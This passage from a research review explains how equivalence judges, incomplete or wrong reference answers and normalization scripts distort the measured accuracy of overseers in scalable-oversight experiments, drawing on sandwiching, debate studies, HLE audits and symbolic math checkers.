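# Judging whether free-form answers match a reference, and what the judge's errors do to measured overseer accuracy

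## What is being measured when an overseer's answers are free-form

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may know more, or reason better, than their supervisors. In experiments, researchers give hard questions to a person or a weaker model, the *overseer*, with help available from a stronger but unreliable AI. They measure how often the overseer reaches the right answer or tells a right answer from a wrong one. The procedure for providing the help is the *oversight protocol*. It may be a chat with an assistant, a debate in which two models argue for opposing answers, or a consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the overseer asks it questions.

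Measuring an overseer's accuracy in such an experiment requires a way to decide which answers are right. This is easy when the overseer picks one of four options. When the overseer writes a sentence, a formula or a quantity with a unit, an *equivalence judge* has to decide whether it means the same as the *reference answer*, which the experimenters treat as correct. The equivalence judge can be a script that tidies up two strings and compares them, a program for symbolic mathematics, a trained classifier or a language model. Debate papers usually call the overseer "the judge", but here the word refers to the equivalence judge. Both the reference answer and the judge can be wrong, and both kinds of error affect the reported accuracy.

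### Sandwiching

Much of this work goes back to *sandwiching*, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than typical non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts then try to get the model to perform reliably without any help from experts, including existing written material. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice without asking a clinician or opening a textbook. At the end of each cycle, the experts judge how well the non-experts did. Experimenters can therefore find out where a protocol failed, although people who oversee very capable future systems will have no experts to call on.

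Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstration in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge, and QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words with a five-minute limit. They could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter assistant. On MMLU, accuracy rose from 57.2% unassisted to 75.4% with the assistant, while the best result from the model alone was 65.6%. On QuALITY, it rose from 48.6% to 76.8%, compared with 66.9% for the model alone.

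A common way to express such a result is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), the share of the distance between a weak baseline and a strong ceiling that the protocol closes. With unassisted participants as the baseline and the published estimates of expert accuracy (90.0% and 93.5%) as the ceiling, the figures of Bowman and colleagues give

PGR = (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2) ≈ 0.55

on MMLU and about 0.63 on QuALITY. These are results from eight people. Each task had five participants answering 100 questions per condition, and the researchers dropped one from each group who had beaten the model without any help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would not.

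There is also some doubt about whether the participants were evaluating what the model said. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found that on MMLU, assisted participants did significantly worse when the conversation ran past one turn. Participants would produce that pattern if they answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise took the model's word. Doing so would raise their accuracy without their evaluating anything the model said. When Recchia and colleagues ran their own study with 192 participants, on topics chosen so that few would know the answers, people who had talked to the model were right 71% of the time, and the model alone was right 75% of the time.

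The 2022 experiment left out the experts in Cotra's plan and let participants talk to the model but not retrain it. The first of these departures matters most for scoring. Bowman and colleagues say they chose multiple-choice tasks so that an existing answer key could replace the experts. An expert can see that a non-expert's unusually phrased answer is right, or that the question was badly put. An answer key can do neither, but multiple-choice tasks rarely require either.

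### Why multiple choice, and why not

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the question's set of correct answers. For most questions the set is large, because natural language allows many paraphrases and mathematics allows endless equivalent expressions. Multiple choice reduces the set to one member, so the grader only has to compare two letters.

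Understandably, oversight researchers have kept to closed questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and consultancy on nine tasks, all cast as a choice between two options, even the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, which originally ask for a number. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used expert-level questions, but its overseer picks from a finite set of candidate answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people each chose between two given statements.

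Picking an answer is easier than producing one, for reasons that have little to do with oversight. For example, an overseer can guess. Suppose an overseer knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly among *m* options on the rest. Expected accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*. A protocol that raises *k* from 0.4 to 0.6 raises accuracy by 20 points on free-form questions, where a blind guess is almost never right, but by only 10 points, from 70% to 80%, on questions with two options.

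Overseers can also use the options themselves to find the answer. They can rule some out on sight, and Chandak and colleagues trained classifiers that often found the right option without seeing the question. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment put each option to the assistant as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the chat in between, and looked for signs of uncertainty or inconsistency. This method is sensible, but it requires a list that contains the right answer, which someone with a real question doesn't have. Bowman and colleagues name their use of unambiguous multiple-choice questions as one limitation of their result.

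In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and free-form versions. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Most models scored roughly 5 to 10% lower when they had to write an answer than when they could choose one, though some instruction-tuned models did unusually well in free form. These models answered alone, so the drop might be larger or smaller for an overseer with a persuasive assistant.

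### Truth, reference and decision

Without multiple-choice options, scoring merges three things that need to be kept separate: whether the answer is true, what the reference answer says, and what the equivalence judge decides. Suppose the question is at what temperature water boils at sea level, and the reference answer is "100 °C". If an overseer writes "212 °F", the answer is true and means the same as the reference, but a script that compares strings will reject it. A judge makes a *false mismatch* when it rejects an answer that means the same as the reference. If another overseer writes "100 °F", a script that strips units before comparing will accept it. A judge makes a *false match* when it accepts an answer that does not mean the same as the reference.

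If the question were instead "Name a prime number between 10 and 20" and the reference answer were "13", an overseer who answered "17" would lose the point despite being right. The judge would have correctly found that 17 does not match 13. This is a *reference error*, which occurs when the reference answer is wrong or is only one of several correct answers. If the reference answer were "15", which is not prime, every overseer who also answered "15" would get credit, again without any mistake by the judge.

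The two kinds of fault can even cancel. A sloppy judge that accepts "17" against a reference of "13" has made a false match, and has thereby given a correct answer the credit it deserved. So a count of the judge's mistakes against the reference does not tell an experimenter how often the final score is right. That takes two rates defined against the truth:

| | Scored correct | Scored incorrect |
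|---|---|---|
| **Truly correct answers** | Se | 1 − Se |
| **Truly incorrect answers** | 1 − Sp | Sp |

*Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of truly correct answers that are scored correct, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of truly incorrect answers that are scored incorrect. Both reflect errors by the judge as well as errors in the reference. The *acceptance gap*, J = Se + Sp − 1, is the rate at which the scoring accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. Scoring is perfect at J = 1, while at J = 0 it accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often, so the scores carry no information about which answers are correct.

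Suppose an overseer writes 200 answers, of which 120 are correct. The scoring accepts 108 of the correct answers and 4 of the 80 incorrect ones. Then Se = 108/120 = 0.90, Sp = 76/80 = 0.95 and J = 0.85. The measured accuracy is 112/200 = 56%, while the true accuracy is 60%.

Se and Sp need separate estimates because graders can err mostly in one direction, which a single agreement rate doesn't show. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a benchmark for sycophancy in language models, checked a language-model grader of free-form responses against four human annotators. On the 35 complete responses with a majority label, the grader agreed with the majority 82.9% of the time, slightly more often than the annotators agreed with one another (77.6%). When it disagreed, it almost always marked a response incorrect that the majority had marked correct. If the majority was right, nearly all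 of the grader's errors lowered Se, though the sample is small.

### The answer task and the verdict task

An equivalence judge can be used in two places in an oversight experiment. In an *answer task*, the overseer gives an answer and the experimenters score it by whether it matches the reference. The experiment of Bowman and colleagues is an answer task that is easy to score, because the answers are letters. A free-form version would hide the four options and have the participant type an answer after chatting with the assistant as before. The equivalence judge would then compare the overseer's typed answer with the reference, and every false mismatch would turn a success of the protocol into a recorded failure.

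In a *verdict task*, an AI gives an answer and the overseer says whether it is right. The overseer's yes or no needs no interpretation, but the experimenters must still know whether the AI's answer was right. When that answer is free-form, they treat the equivalence judge's decision as the truth. Verdict tasks resemble much ordinary use because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

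*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a verdict task. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a problem. In the debate condition, a critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and the proposer and critic each argued their case. In the consultancy condition, the proposer argued alone. A weaker model, the overseer, read the exchange and labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+ and 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples and produces a grid of coloured cells.

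The researchers picked these two sets because their answers are easy to check. A program is right if it passes hidden tests, and a puzzle solution is right if every cell matches the target grid. They reported macro-F1 instead of plain accuracy because one of their proposers solves about 74% of the programming tasks, so an overseer that always says "correct" would be about 74% accurate on that proposer's programs. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into one score for the correct solutions and another for the incorrect ones, then averages the two with equal weight. Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings of models and made no detectable difference in the other two. In one of the three, a simpler prompt for the overseer cut the gain from 14 points to about 7. Most of the benefit came from overseers endorsing fewer wrong solutions.

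These gains are meaningful only if the tests are correct. Elasky and colleagues report that in earlier debate experiments on another programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, overseers in debates endorsed 90% of the solutions that the tests marked as wrong, against 30% for overseers who saw only the proposed solution. This made debate look harmful, but the researchers traced the effect to faults in the benchmark. One task asks for a value for each day in a range and says that both end dates are included, so 1 to 10 January should give ten values, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten and the overseer endorsed them, but the programs failed the test, so the overseer's correct verdict was recorded as an error.

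When the answer is a program, hidden tests serve as both the reference and the judge, and they can err in either direction. Elasky and colleagues had language models review all 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks, with further checks on the proposed repairs, and the review flagged 646 tasks. The problems included 358 faulty tests, which tend to reject good programs and so lower Se, and 243 tests so weak that trivial programs pass, which lowers Sp. These counts come from models rather than a panel of programmers, but the review independently found nine of ten bugs that users had already reported publicly.

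Elasky and colleagues tried mathematics problems with short final answers but gave them up because a matching answer is little evidence about the reasoning an overseer is supposed to check, not because the answers were hard to match. In one pilot debate, the proposer reached the right number through a step it had not justified, and the critic let the step pass. Graded by the number, this debate was a success. Their other example is less convincing. The proposer's answer was wrong and the critic approved it, but comparison with the official answer exposed the mistake, as a reference answer is meant to do. The worry is still sound for anyone who wants verdicts on arguments, because even a perfect equivalence judge checks only the final answer.

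### How few experiments score free text

Verdict tasks do not need an equivalence judge. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people rate the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by an AI, and scored their ratings against labels from high-quality human raters. Unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time and an AI rater 87.7%. Because this design never compares one text with another, it cannot produce false matches or false mismatches. However, the labels can still be wrong, the experimenters had to make their own scoring rule (a rating of "unsupported" or "disputed" counted as "inaccurate"), and people have to label every item.

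Few oversight experiments appear to score free text by matching it to a reference. The clearest case is the study by Goel and colleagues, which uses matching only in a supporting role. A large set of models gave free-text answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without their options. Nine language models then acted as overseers and judged each answer right or wrong from their own knowledge, without seeing a reference. The main analysis instead measured how good each answering model was by its score on the same questions in multiple-choice form. One overseer, Qwen2.5-72B, judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B only 67%, although their multiple-choice scores were 41% and 51% respectively.

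Multiple-choice scores are an imprecise proxy for free-form accuracy, because a model can pick the right option and still write a wrong answer to the same question. Goel and colleagues therefore added a check that uses equivalence judges. Five language models read each free-text answer alongside the full list of options, with each option marked right or wrong, and decided by majority vote whether the answer was correct. By this standard, the overseers accepted too many wrong answers. The accuracy of the standard itself is harder to judge. Goel and colleagues report that a qualitative analysis found it to be of high quality, but they give no Se or Sp for it, and all five judges were also among the nine overseers under study.

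## Writing the reference answer and the rule for what counts as a match

The question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two right answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use this example in *What Is a Clarification?* to show that the correct answers to a question form a set of meanings rather than wordings. "Holloway" and "the actor Sterling Holloway" count as one answer, and "Scarlett Johansson" is another.

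When a question has several correct answers, the reference usually gives only one, so even an equivalence judge that handles paraphrase perfectly will reject the others. This error is easy to miss in a debate. One debater could argue for Holloway and the other for Johansson, both correctly, and the experimenters would still record the overseer's choice as a success or a failure of debate.

Before collecting any answers, experimenters therefore need to write a reference that covers the set as well as possible and a rule for how far an answer may differ from the reference and still match it.

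### What the matching rule has to settle

*How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) sorts free-form answers into eight classes. For a request to name three cities in Europe, an answer can repeat the reference exactly, reword it, give three other European cities, add true remarks about the cities, name only two, or include a city outside Europe. The last two classes are answers that contradict the reference or the question and answers that are wrong in some other way. Human annotators relabelled 1,638 of the 8,827 examples in the paper's dataset and mostly agreed with the labels that language models had assigned (Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). People can apparently apply such classes fairly consistently, at least to answers written with a model's help to illustrate them.

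Yotkova and colleagues rank the classes from most to least correct. Most oversight experiments need a yes-or-no judgment, so the experimenter has to decide how far down the ranking an answer still counts as correct.

Numerical answers need a tolerance. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents HLE, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. Its grading instructions allow a "small margin of error" on numerical problems but leave the size of the margin to the language model that grades the answers. The size matters in a chemistry question from HLE about a complex of three protein molecules and three lipid molecules. The complex has a total mass of 101,553 daltons, of which each lipid contributes 1,501. Suppose an overseer had to give the total. A judge that requires the exact figure would reject "101.6 kDa", which is the correct mass rounded and given in kilodaltons.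 A judge with a 2% tolerance would accept 100,052 daltons, the mass of the complex with one lipid missing. Converting units and then allowing 1% avoids both mistakes, though it would also accept an arithmetic slip of up to about 1,000 daltons. The right tolerance depends on how close the nearest plausible wrong answer is, so it can differ from question to question.

It is harder to decide how specific an answer must be. In another HLE question, a patient has a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, and the correct location of the damage is the midbrain. "The brainstem" is a true answer, since the midbrain is part of the brainstem. But much of the reticular formation, the original and mistaken reference answer, is also in the brainstem, so an overseer who believed that answer could also say "the brainstem". It is reasonable to accept answers more specific than the reference, if they are consistent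 with it, and to reject coarser ones. Some true answers will then score nothing, so it is only fair to tell overseers how much detail they need to give. Leaving the decision to the judge adds noise. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) ran four language-model graders twice on up to 427 short answers, and labels such as "coarser" and "partial" were among the least repeatable.

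*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a partial answer from a test of language models on questions about hospital patients. Asked for a patient's history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported episodes in December 2020 and May 2022 but left out admissions in June and August 2022. Everything it reported was true, but Cahoon and colleagues warn that the omission could mislead a diagnosis, which is a good reason to score the answer as incorrect. Under that rule, an overseer who recovers half the history gets the same score as one who recovers none of it. Scoring the fraction of admissions recovered would preserve the difference, but a score of one half is neither correct nor incorrect, so Se and Sp would no longer apply directly. It would also treat every fact as equally important, a limitation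 Cahoon and colleagues acknowledge in their own scoring. An experimenter can report the strict score as the main result and the fraction beside it.

A correct answer can also include a false statement. Suppose an overseer answers the question about the 1967 film with "Sterling Holloway, who also voiced Baloo the bear". The name is correct, but Holloway did not voice Baloo. Feng and colleagues penalize only a "material error", which they define as a false statement about the thing asked, so this answer passes. If the overseer picked up the remark about Baloo from an unreliable assistant, the score will not show it.

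A rule that instead rejects any claim the reference does not support also penalizes true additions. Cahoon and colleagues measured the share of facts in a model's response that also appeared in the reference answer, and the best system scored only 0.63. But when they checked the responses to 50 randomly chosen questions against the patients' records, 99.2% of the facts were faithful to the record. Automatic scoring is also less reliable at telling true additions from false ones. Yotkova and colleagues' metric ranked an exact answer above an invalid one about 98% of the time, but ranked an answer with true additions above one with false additions only about 69% of the time.

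Hedged answers matter more in oversight experiments than in ordinary benchmarks. An overseer who cannot decide between two debaters may write down both of their answers. If the judge accepts anything that contains the reference, this earns full marks in every debate where one side is right, and the score no longer shows whether the overseer can tell which side that is. It is safer to accept a list of alternatives only when all of them are correct, and to treat "probably Holloway" as "Holloway". An overseer who narrows the answer to two candidates and lists both then gets no credit, whereas Feng and colleagues give such answers a quarter of a point.

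Experimenters also need a rule for overseers who give no answer. Feng and colleagues compared two ways of assigning confidence to a model's answers, using 144 answers that people had labelled correct or incorrect. The two methods differed by 0.017 on the study's error measure, with a 95% interval that included zero. When they also counted 32 abstentions as failures, the difference grew to 0.051 and the interval excluded zero.

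Any of these choices can favour one oversight protocol over another. For example, if overseers write longer answers after a chat with an assistant than they do alone, a strict rule on additions will make the chat look worse. Experimenters should therefore set the rule before they see any answers.

### How often references are wrong

HLE is the best-studied case, partly because the way it was built made errors likely. Contributors had to submit questions that leading models got wrong. A question with a wrong reference answer meets that requirement almost automatically, because a model that answers correctly will not match the reference. Reviewers also did not have to verify a question's full rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes.

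Suppose, for example, that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong reference, and that the organizers discard the 80% of the other 950 that models answer correctly. That leaves 190 sound questions and about 50 flawed ones, which raises the share of wrong references from 5% to 21%. Oversight researchers run the same risk when they keep only the questions that a weak overseer fails.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used human experts and its own tools to check HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that 29 ± 3.7% had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the reference answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever existed, that it is probably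 a solid, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases do not count it as terrestrial matter.

Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and reported a figure of about 18% (15.4% across the whole benchmark). This figure is a rate of disagreement among experts, though people often quote it as HLE's error rate, and it depends on how many experts must object before a question counts as disputed. When one objection was enough, a rule Phan and colleagues consider close to FutureHouse's method, the figure rose to 25%. That accounts for seven of the eleven percentage points between the two audits. The other four could easily come from differences in question selection or standard of evidence, or from sampling error.

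Both figures only approximate the share of wrong references, because a single reviewer who disagrees can be mistaken, and reviewers who all agree can have missed the same error.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts reviewed each question, language models attempted it up to eight times, and in-house experts made the decision. They passed 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions needed changes only to the worked solution, which doesn't affect scoring, and "uncertain" means that the experts could not establish whether the question was sound. The 73% of questions that were revised or left as uncertain is therefore not the share of HLE that is wrong.

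The scores are a better guide to how many faults matter. After the revision, models gained about 8 to 12 points on the text-only questions overall, and 30 to 40 on those whose wording or answer had changed. If the unchanged questions score about the same in both versions, the overall gain equals the gain on the changed questions multiplied by their share of the total. For GPT-5.2, the gains were 9.95 and 38.04 points, which implies a share of 26%. The share is also 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the wording or answer serious enough to revise, not counting any faults among the uncertain questions.

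The gains may be somewhat inflated. Zhai and colleagues used language models to propose and check repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but they may have leaned towards answers that models tend to give.

Most reference answers that needed correcting were simply wrong. Such errors accounted for about 70% of the faults in chemistry answers and 97% in biology and medicine, well ahead of vagueness, missing parts and formatting. One computer science question concerned a method in which a small draft model proposes words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. It asked what share of proposals the larger model should be expected to accept if both models are identical. The reference was "less than 1", because different computations on a graphics chip can give slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the algorithm. The correction is sensible,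 but the original answer had some basis in how real hardware behaves, and the question could also be described as having two defensible readings.

Among the questions that failed the first check, expert reviewers could usually decide whether a mathematics or biology answer was right, and they judged 37% and 38% of these answers invalid, respectively. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they marked about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers uncertain. An experimenter who picks questions from these three subjects may be unable to buy reliable reference answers at a reasonable price.

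With a quarter of the references wrong, an overseer who answered every question correctly would score about 75% if the judge followed the reference. Language model judges do not always follow it.

### How often references are incomplete

Cahoon and colleagues tested this directly. Their benchmark contains 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient, each with a reference answer drawn from the patient's earlier notes. For 100 of these questions, they had a language model generate other readings, each with its own answer. Four physicians then checked them. A reading counted as valid only if it narrowed the original question, for instance to a particular period or clinical focus, and its answer also correctly answered the original.

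The physicians found at least one further valid reading for 87 of the 100 questions, with about three on average. Cahoon and colleagues then rescored the models' responses, using the reference that best fit each one. The share of reference facts that a response contained rose by 0.12, a relative gain of 31%. The share of a response's facts that appeared in the reference rose by 0.14, or 45%. The best and worst systems kept their ranks, but one combination of model and search method rose from tenth to fourth on the first measure.

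Cahoon and colleagues describe this as the most optimistic way to score, and the increases are best read as upper limits. A response that can match any of four references has more chances of a good score than a response with one, even if the extra references add nothing. A doctor who asks such a question also usually has one reading in mind. Questions about a long medical history are unusually open, so the figure of 87 in 100 probably doesn't apply to questions with short factual answers.

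Short factual answers have the same problem on a smaller scale. Feng and colleagues studied EVOUNA, a collection of five systems' answers to general-knowledge questions. Each question has a list of reference answers, and each system's answer has a label for whether it agrees with them. Two annotators, who did not see the references, looked up the facts behind 400 of the systems' answers, and a third settled their disagreements. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers EVOUNA marks incorrect are correct, while only about 4% of those it marks correct are incorrect.

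A better judge does not solve this problem if it has only the same reference list. Feng and colleagues examined 26 answers that are marked incorrect in EVOUNA but that their annotators judged correct. Language models given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while those also given facts retrieved from Wikipedia scored them 0.65 to 0.78. In a larger sample of 624 answers, a yes-or-no judge working from the references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the list was incomplete.

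### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to drop questions that have more than one correct answer. Phan and colleagues removed open-ended questions from HLE, along with questions whose answers are rounded numbers. Filtering takes little effort and leaves fewer cases for the matching rule to cover. But it also changes what the experiment is about, because overseers of real systems will face many questions that the filter would remove. Of the 100 medical questions that Cahoon and colleagues examined, at most 13 would remain, and those would hardly represent what doctors ask.

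Listing several references keeps those questions. It works well when there are few correct answers and someone can find them all, as with the two *Jungle Book* films. The EVOUNA result shows how many correct answers a list can still miss. Each added entry could also be wrong, and it makes a lucky guess more likely to match. Listing every answer is impractical for some questions, such as one that asks for any three European cities. For these, the experimenter can replace the reference with a condition, such as "three different cities, all in Europe", and have the judge check whether the answer meets it.

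The third option is to rewrite the question so that it has only one answer. Tang and colleagues require a rewritten question to have exactly one answer, and that answer must also be correct for the original question. "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film *The Jungle Book*?" meets both conditions. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 animated film?" has only one answer but fails the second condition because it asks about a different character. When Zhai and colleagues repaired HLE, they similarly made as few edits as possible and preserved what each question was meant to test.

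Rewriting ambiguous questions is probably the best remedy for a new experiment, because it removes the ambiguity for both the overseers and the judge. But it takes a lot of work. Zhai and colleagues had two expert teams repair each question independently and a further group choose between the results. Rewriting can also remove part of the overseer's job. A good overseer should notice when two debaters disagree because they have read a question differently, and has no chance to do so once the question has been rewritten.

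Of these methods, only adding references helps with answers that overseers have already given. Experimenters can also ask experts to adjudicate mismatches, which means reviewing each answer the judge rejected and deciding whether it was correct. Experts can identify correct answers that are worded unusually or missing from the reference list, and they spend no time on answers that already match. However, because they don't review accepted answers, they can't correct the ones the judge accepted wrongly.

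### Why adjudicating only mismatches raises the score

Having an expert review only the rejected answers can raise the score but not lower it. Some accepted answers are also wrong, either because the judge matched them to the reference by mistake or because the reference itself is wrong, and finding them requires reviewing the accepted answers too. If the judge accepts a share *a* of all answers and a share *f* of those are wrong, the score will be too high by *a* × *f* even after an expert has judged every rejected answer correctly.

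This constructed example uses the rates from Feng and colleagues to illustrate the size of the effect. It assumes that 4% of accepted answers are wrong and 30% of rejected answers are right, whatever the protocol. The judge accepts 60% of protocol A's answers and 90% of protocol B's.

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| **Score before adjudication** | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| **Score after adjudicating mismatches** | 72.0% | 93.0% |
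| **True accuracy** | 69.6% | 89.4% |

Adjudication makes protocol A's score more accurate, from 9.6 points too low to 2.4 points too high, but makes protocol B's less accurate, from 0.6 to 3.6 points too high. The measured gap between the protocols is now 21.0 points, while the true gap is 19.8. Hiring more experts to review the mismatches would not help, because all the remaining errors are in answers that nobody reviews.

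An automatic version of the procedure shifts in the same direction. FactForm, the grader Feng and colleagues designed, generally accepts answers that match the reference and checks the others against retrieved facts, though it marks down matching answers that contain a material error. Compared with a yes-or-no judge that sees only the references, it reduced the average credit that correct answers lose from 0.198 to 0.082 and raised the average credit given to incorrect answers from 0.027 to 0.073. This is an improvement overall, but the extra credit for incorrect answers raises the score of every overseer who gives them.

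Experts who know that the judge has rejected every answer in front of them may look for reasons to be generous. The remedy is to mix in some randomly chosen accepted answers without saying which are which. Feng and colleagues had annotators label all 167 answers on which FactForm and the reference-based judges disagreed, plus 233 drawn at random from the other 831, and weighted the results to represent the full set.

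Experimenters can make a similar mistake with verdict tasks. If they review only disagreements, such as when an overseer accepts an AI's answer that was scored as wrong, every correction turns a recorded error into a success. Cases where the overseer and the scoring are both wrong still count as successes. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by reviewing every task in BigCodeBench, including those where the overseers and the tests had agreed.

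## Normalization scripts and symbolic math checkers

A program that follows fixed rules is the cheapest way to apply a reference answer and a matching rule. Such programs have long graded short-answer benchmarks, and they still supply the reward in much reasoning-model training. They seldom accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one, so in an oversight experiment they mainly lower Se. The size of this effect depends on how overseers write their answers and on settings that few papers report.

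### From an overseer's text to a verdict

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, an open-source checker for mathematical answers, extracts the final answer from a text, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference. Mathematics datasets often use LaTeX notation, so the reference for one half might be `\frac{1}{2}`. Suppose an overseer writes, "The consultant convinced me, so the probability is 0.5." The script tries search patterns in order, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches in several places, the script tries the last match first. It keeps the first match that it can convert into a mathematical expression, which here is 0.5.

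Extraction can lose a correct answer. Another overseer types `x = \frac{1}{2}` without the dollar signs or brackets that mark a formula in LaTeX. Hugging Face warns that a script looking for LaTeX then extracts nothing, and the answer counts as wrong. Extraction can also pick up the wrong part of an answer. A script that takes the last number will extract 0.25 from "The probability is 0.5, not 0.25". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic grading, reports that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

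Next, the script *normalizes* the strings by removing differences that should not matter. For mathematics, it deletes spaces and layout commands, repairs malformed fractions, turns 10% into 0.1 and drops units. For factual answers, the usual script lowercases the text and deletes punctuation and articles. Any of these steps can also remove a difference that matters. Lowercasing makes "Co" (cobalt) and "CO" (carbon monoxide) identical, and deleting punctuation turns "1.5" into "15".

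The simplest comparison is *exact match*, which accepts an answer if its normalized string equals that of any listed reference. *Word overlap* gives partial credit. It combines the share of the answer's words that are in the reference (precision, *P*) and the share of the reference's words that are in the answer (recall, *R*) as F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). For the reference "Sterling Holloway", the answer "the actor Sterling Holloway" has *P* = 2/3 after the script drops "the", *R* = 1 and F1 = 0.8. The answer "not Sterling Holloway" also scores 0.8, so no F1 threshold can accept the first answer and reject the second.

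Checkers usually compare numbers within a tolerance. With a relative tolerance ε, a checker accepts an answer *a* against a reference *r* if |*a* − *r*| ≤ ε|*r*|. This lets 0.33333 match 1/3, but the permitted error grows with |*r*|.

The last test is algebraic. The script *parses* each answer string into a tree of operations, then uses SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, to subtract one answer from the other and simplify the result. For example, (*x* − 1)² and *x*² − 2*x* + 1 are different strings and trees, but their difference simplifies to zero. The SymPy wiki page *Development Tips* gives this as the best way to test equality.

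A checker can extract a correct answer and still reject it because it misreads the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives an example in which the question asks for the number of points where the diagonals of a convex *n*-sided polygon cross, if no three meet at one point. The reference is `C_n^4`, the number of ways to choose four of the *n* corners. A model answered *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24, which is equal, but a rule-based checker rejected it. A parser that does not know this notation will read `C_n` as a variable raised to the fourth power, and the checker then cannot show that the two expressions are equal. Writing the reference out in full would have avoided the error.

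In another of their examples, the reference is π/4 and the rejected answer is 45°. The two angles are equal, but a script that drops the degree sign as a unit will compare 45 with about 0.785. Dropping units can also cause false matches, as with "100 °F" and "100 °C".

Even the order of the two inputs can matter. Math-Verify accepts the interval (1, 2) as an answer when the reference is the inequality 1 < *x* < 2, but rejects the inequality as an answer when the interval is the reference. Hugging Face chose this behaviour so that a model asked to solve an inequality cannot earn credit by copying it out. The restriction is on by default, but an experimenter whose overseers have no such incentive can switch it off.

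### Why a failed proof of equality is not a mismatch

A grading script typically returns "incorrect" when it cannot simplify the difference between two answers to zero. The answers may still be equal, because the script's methods can fail to prove equality.

No program can determine in every case whether two expressions are equivalent. In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every expression in a certain class, whether the expression equals zero everywhere. The class contains expressions built from rational numbers, a few constants such as π, a variable, and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions. The problem is solvable for some narrower classes, such as polynomials with rational coefficients, which a program can always expand and compare term by term. Few answers in an oversight experiment are likely to run into Richardson's limit,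 but a script can fail to resolve much simpler cases because its simplification rules are incomplete or it runs out of time.

When simplification fails on an expression that probably equals zero, *Development Tips* recommends SymPy's second test, which evaluates the expression numerically at random points. Two answers are unequal as functions if they differ at some point by more than rounding error, and very probably equal if they agree at many points. The points must be values the question allows, because √(*x*²) equals *x* only when *x* is not negative. With both tests, a script can return "equal", "unequal" or "undecided", and the experimenter can send the undecided answers to a person.

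Some formal mathematics benchmarks ask a model to translate an ordinary theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. BEq+, a checker for such translations, tries to prove that the model's statement and the reference statement imply each other. If its fixed set of proof methods fails, it reports "not proven", even if the two statements are equivalent.

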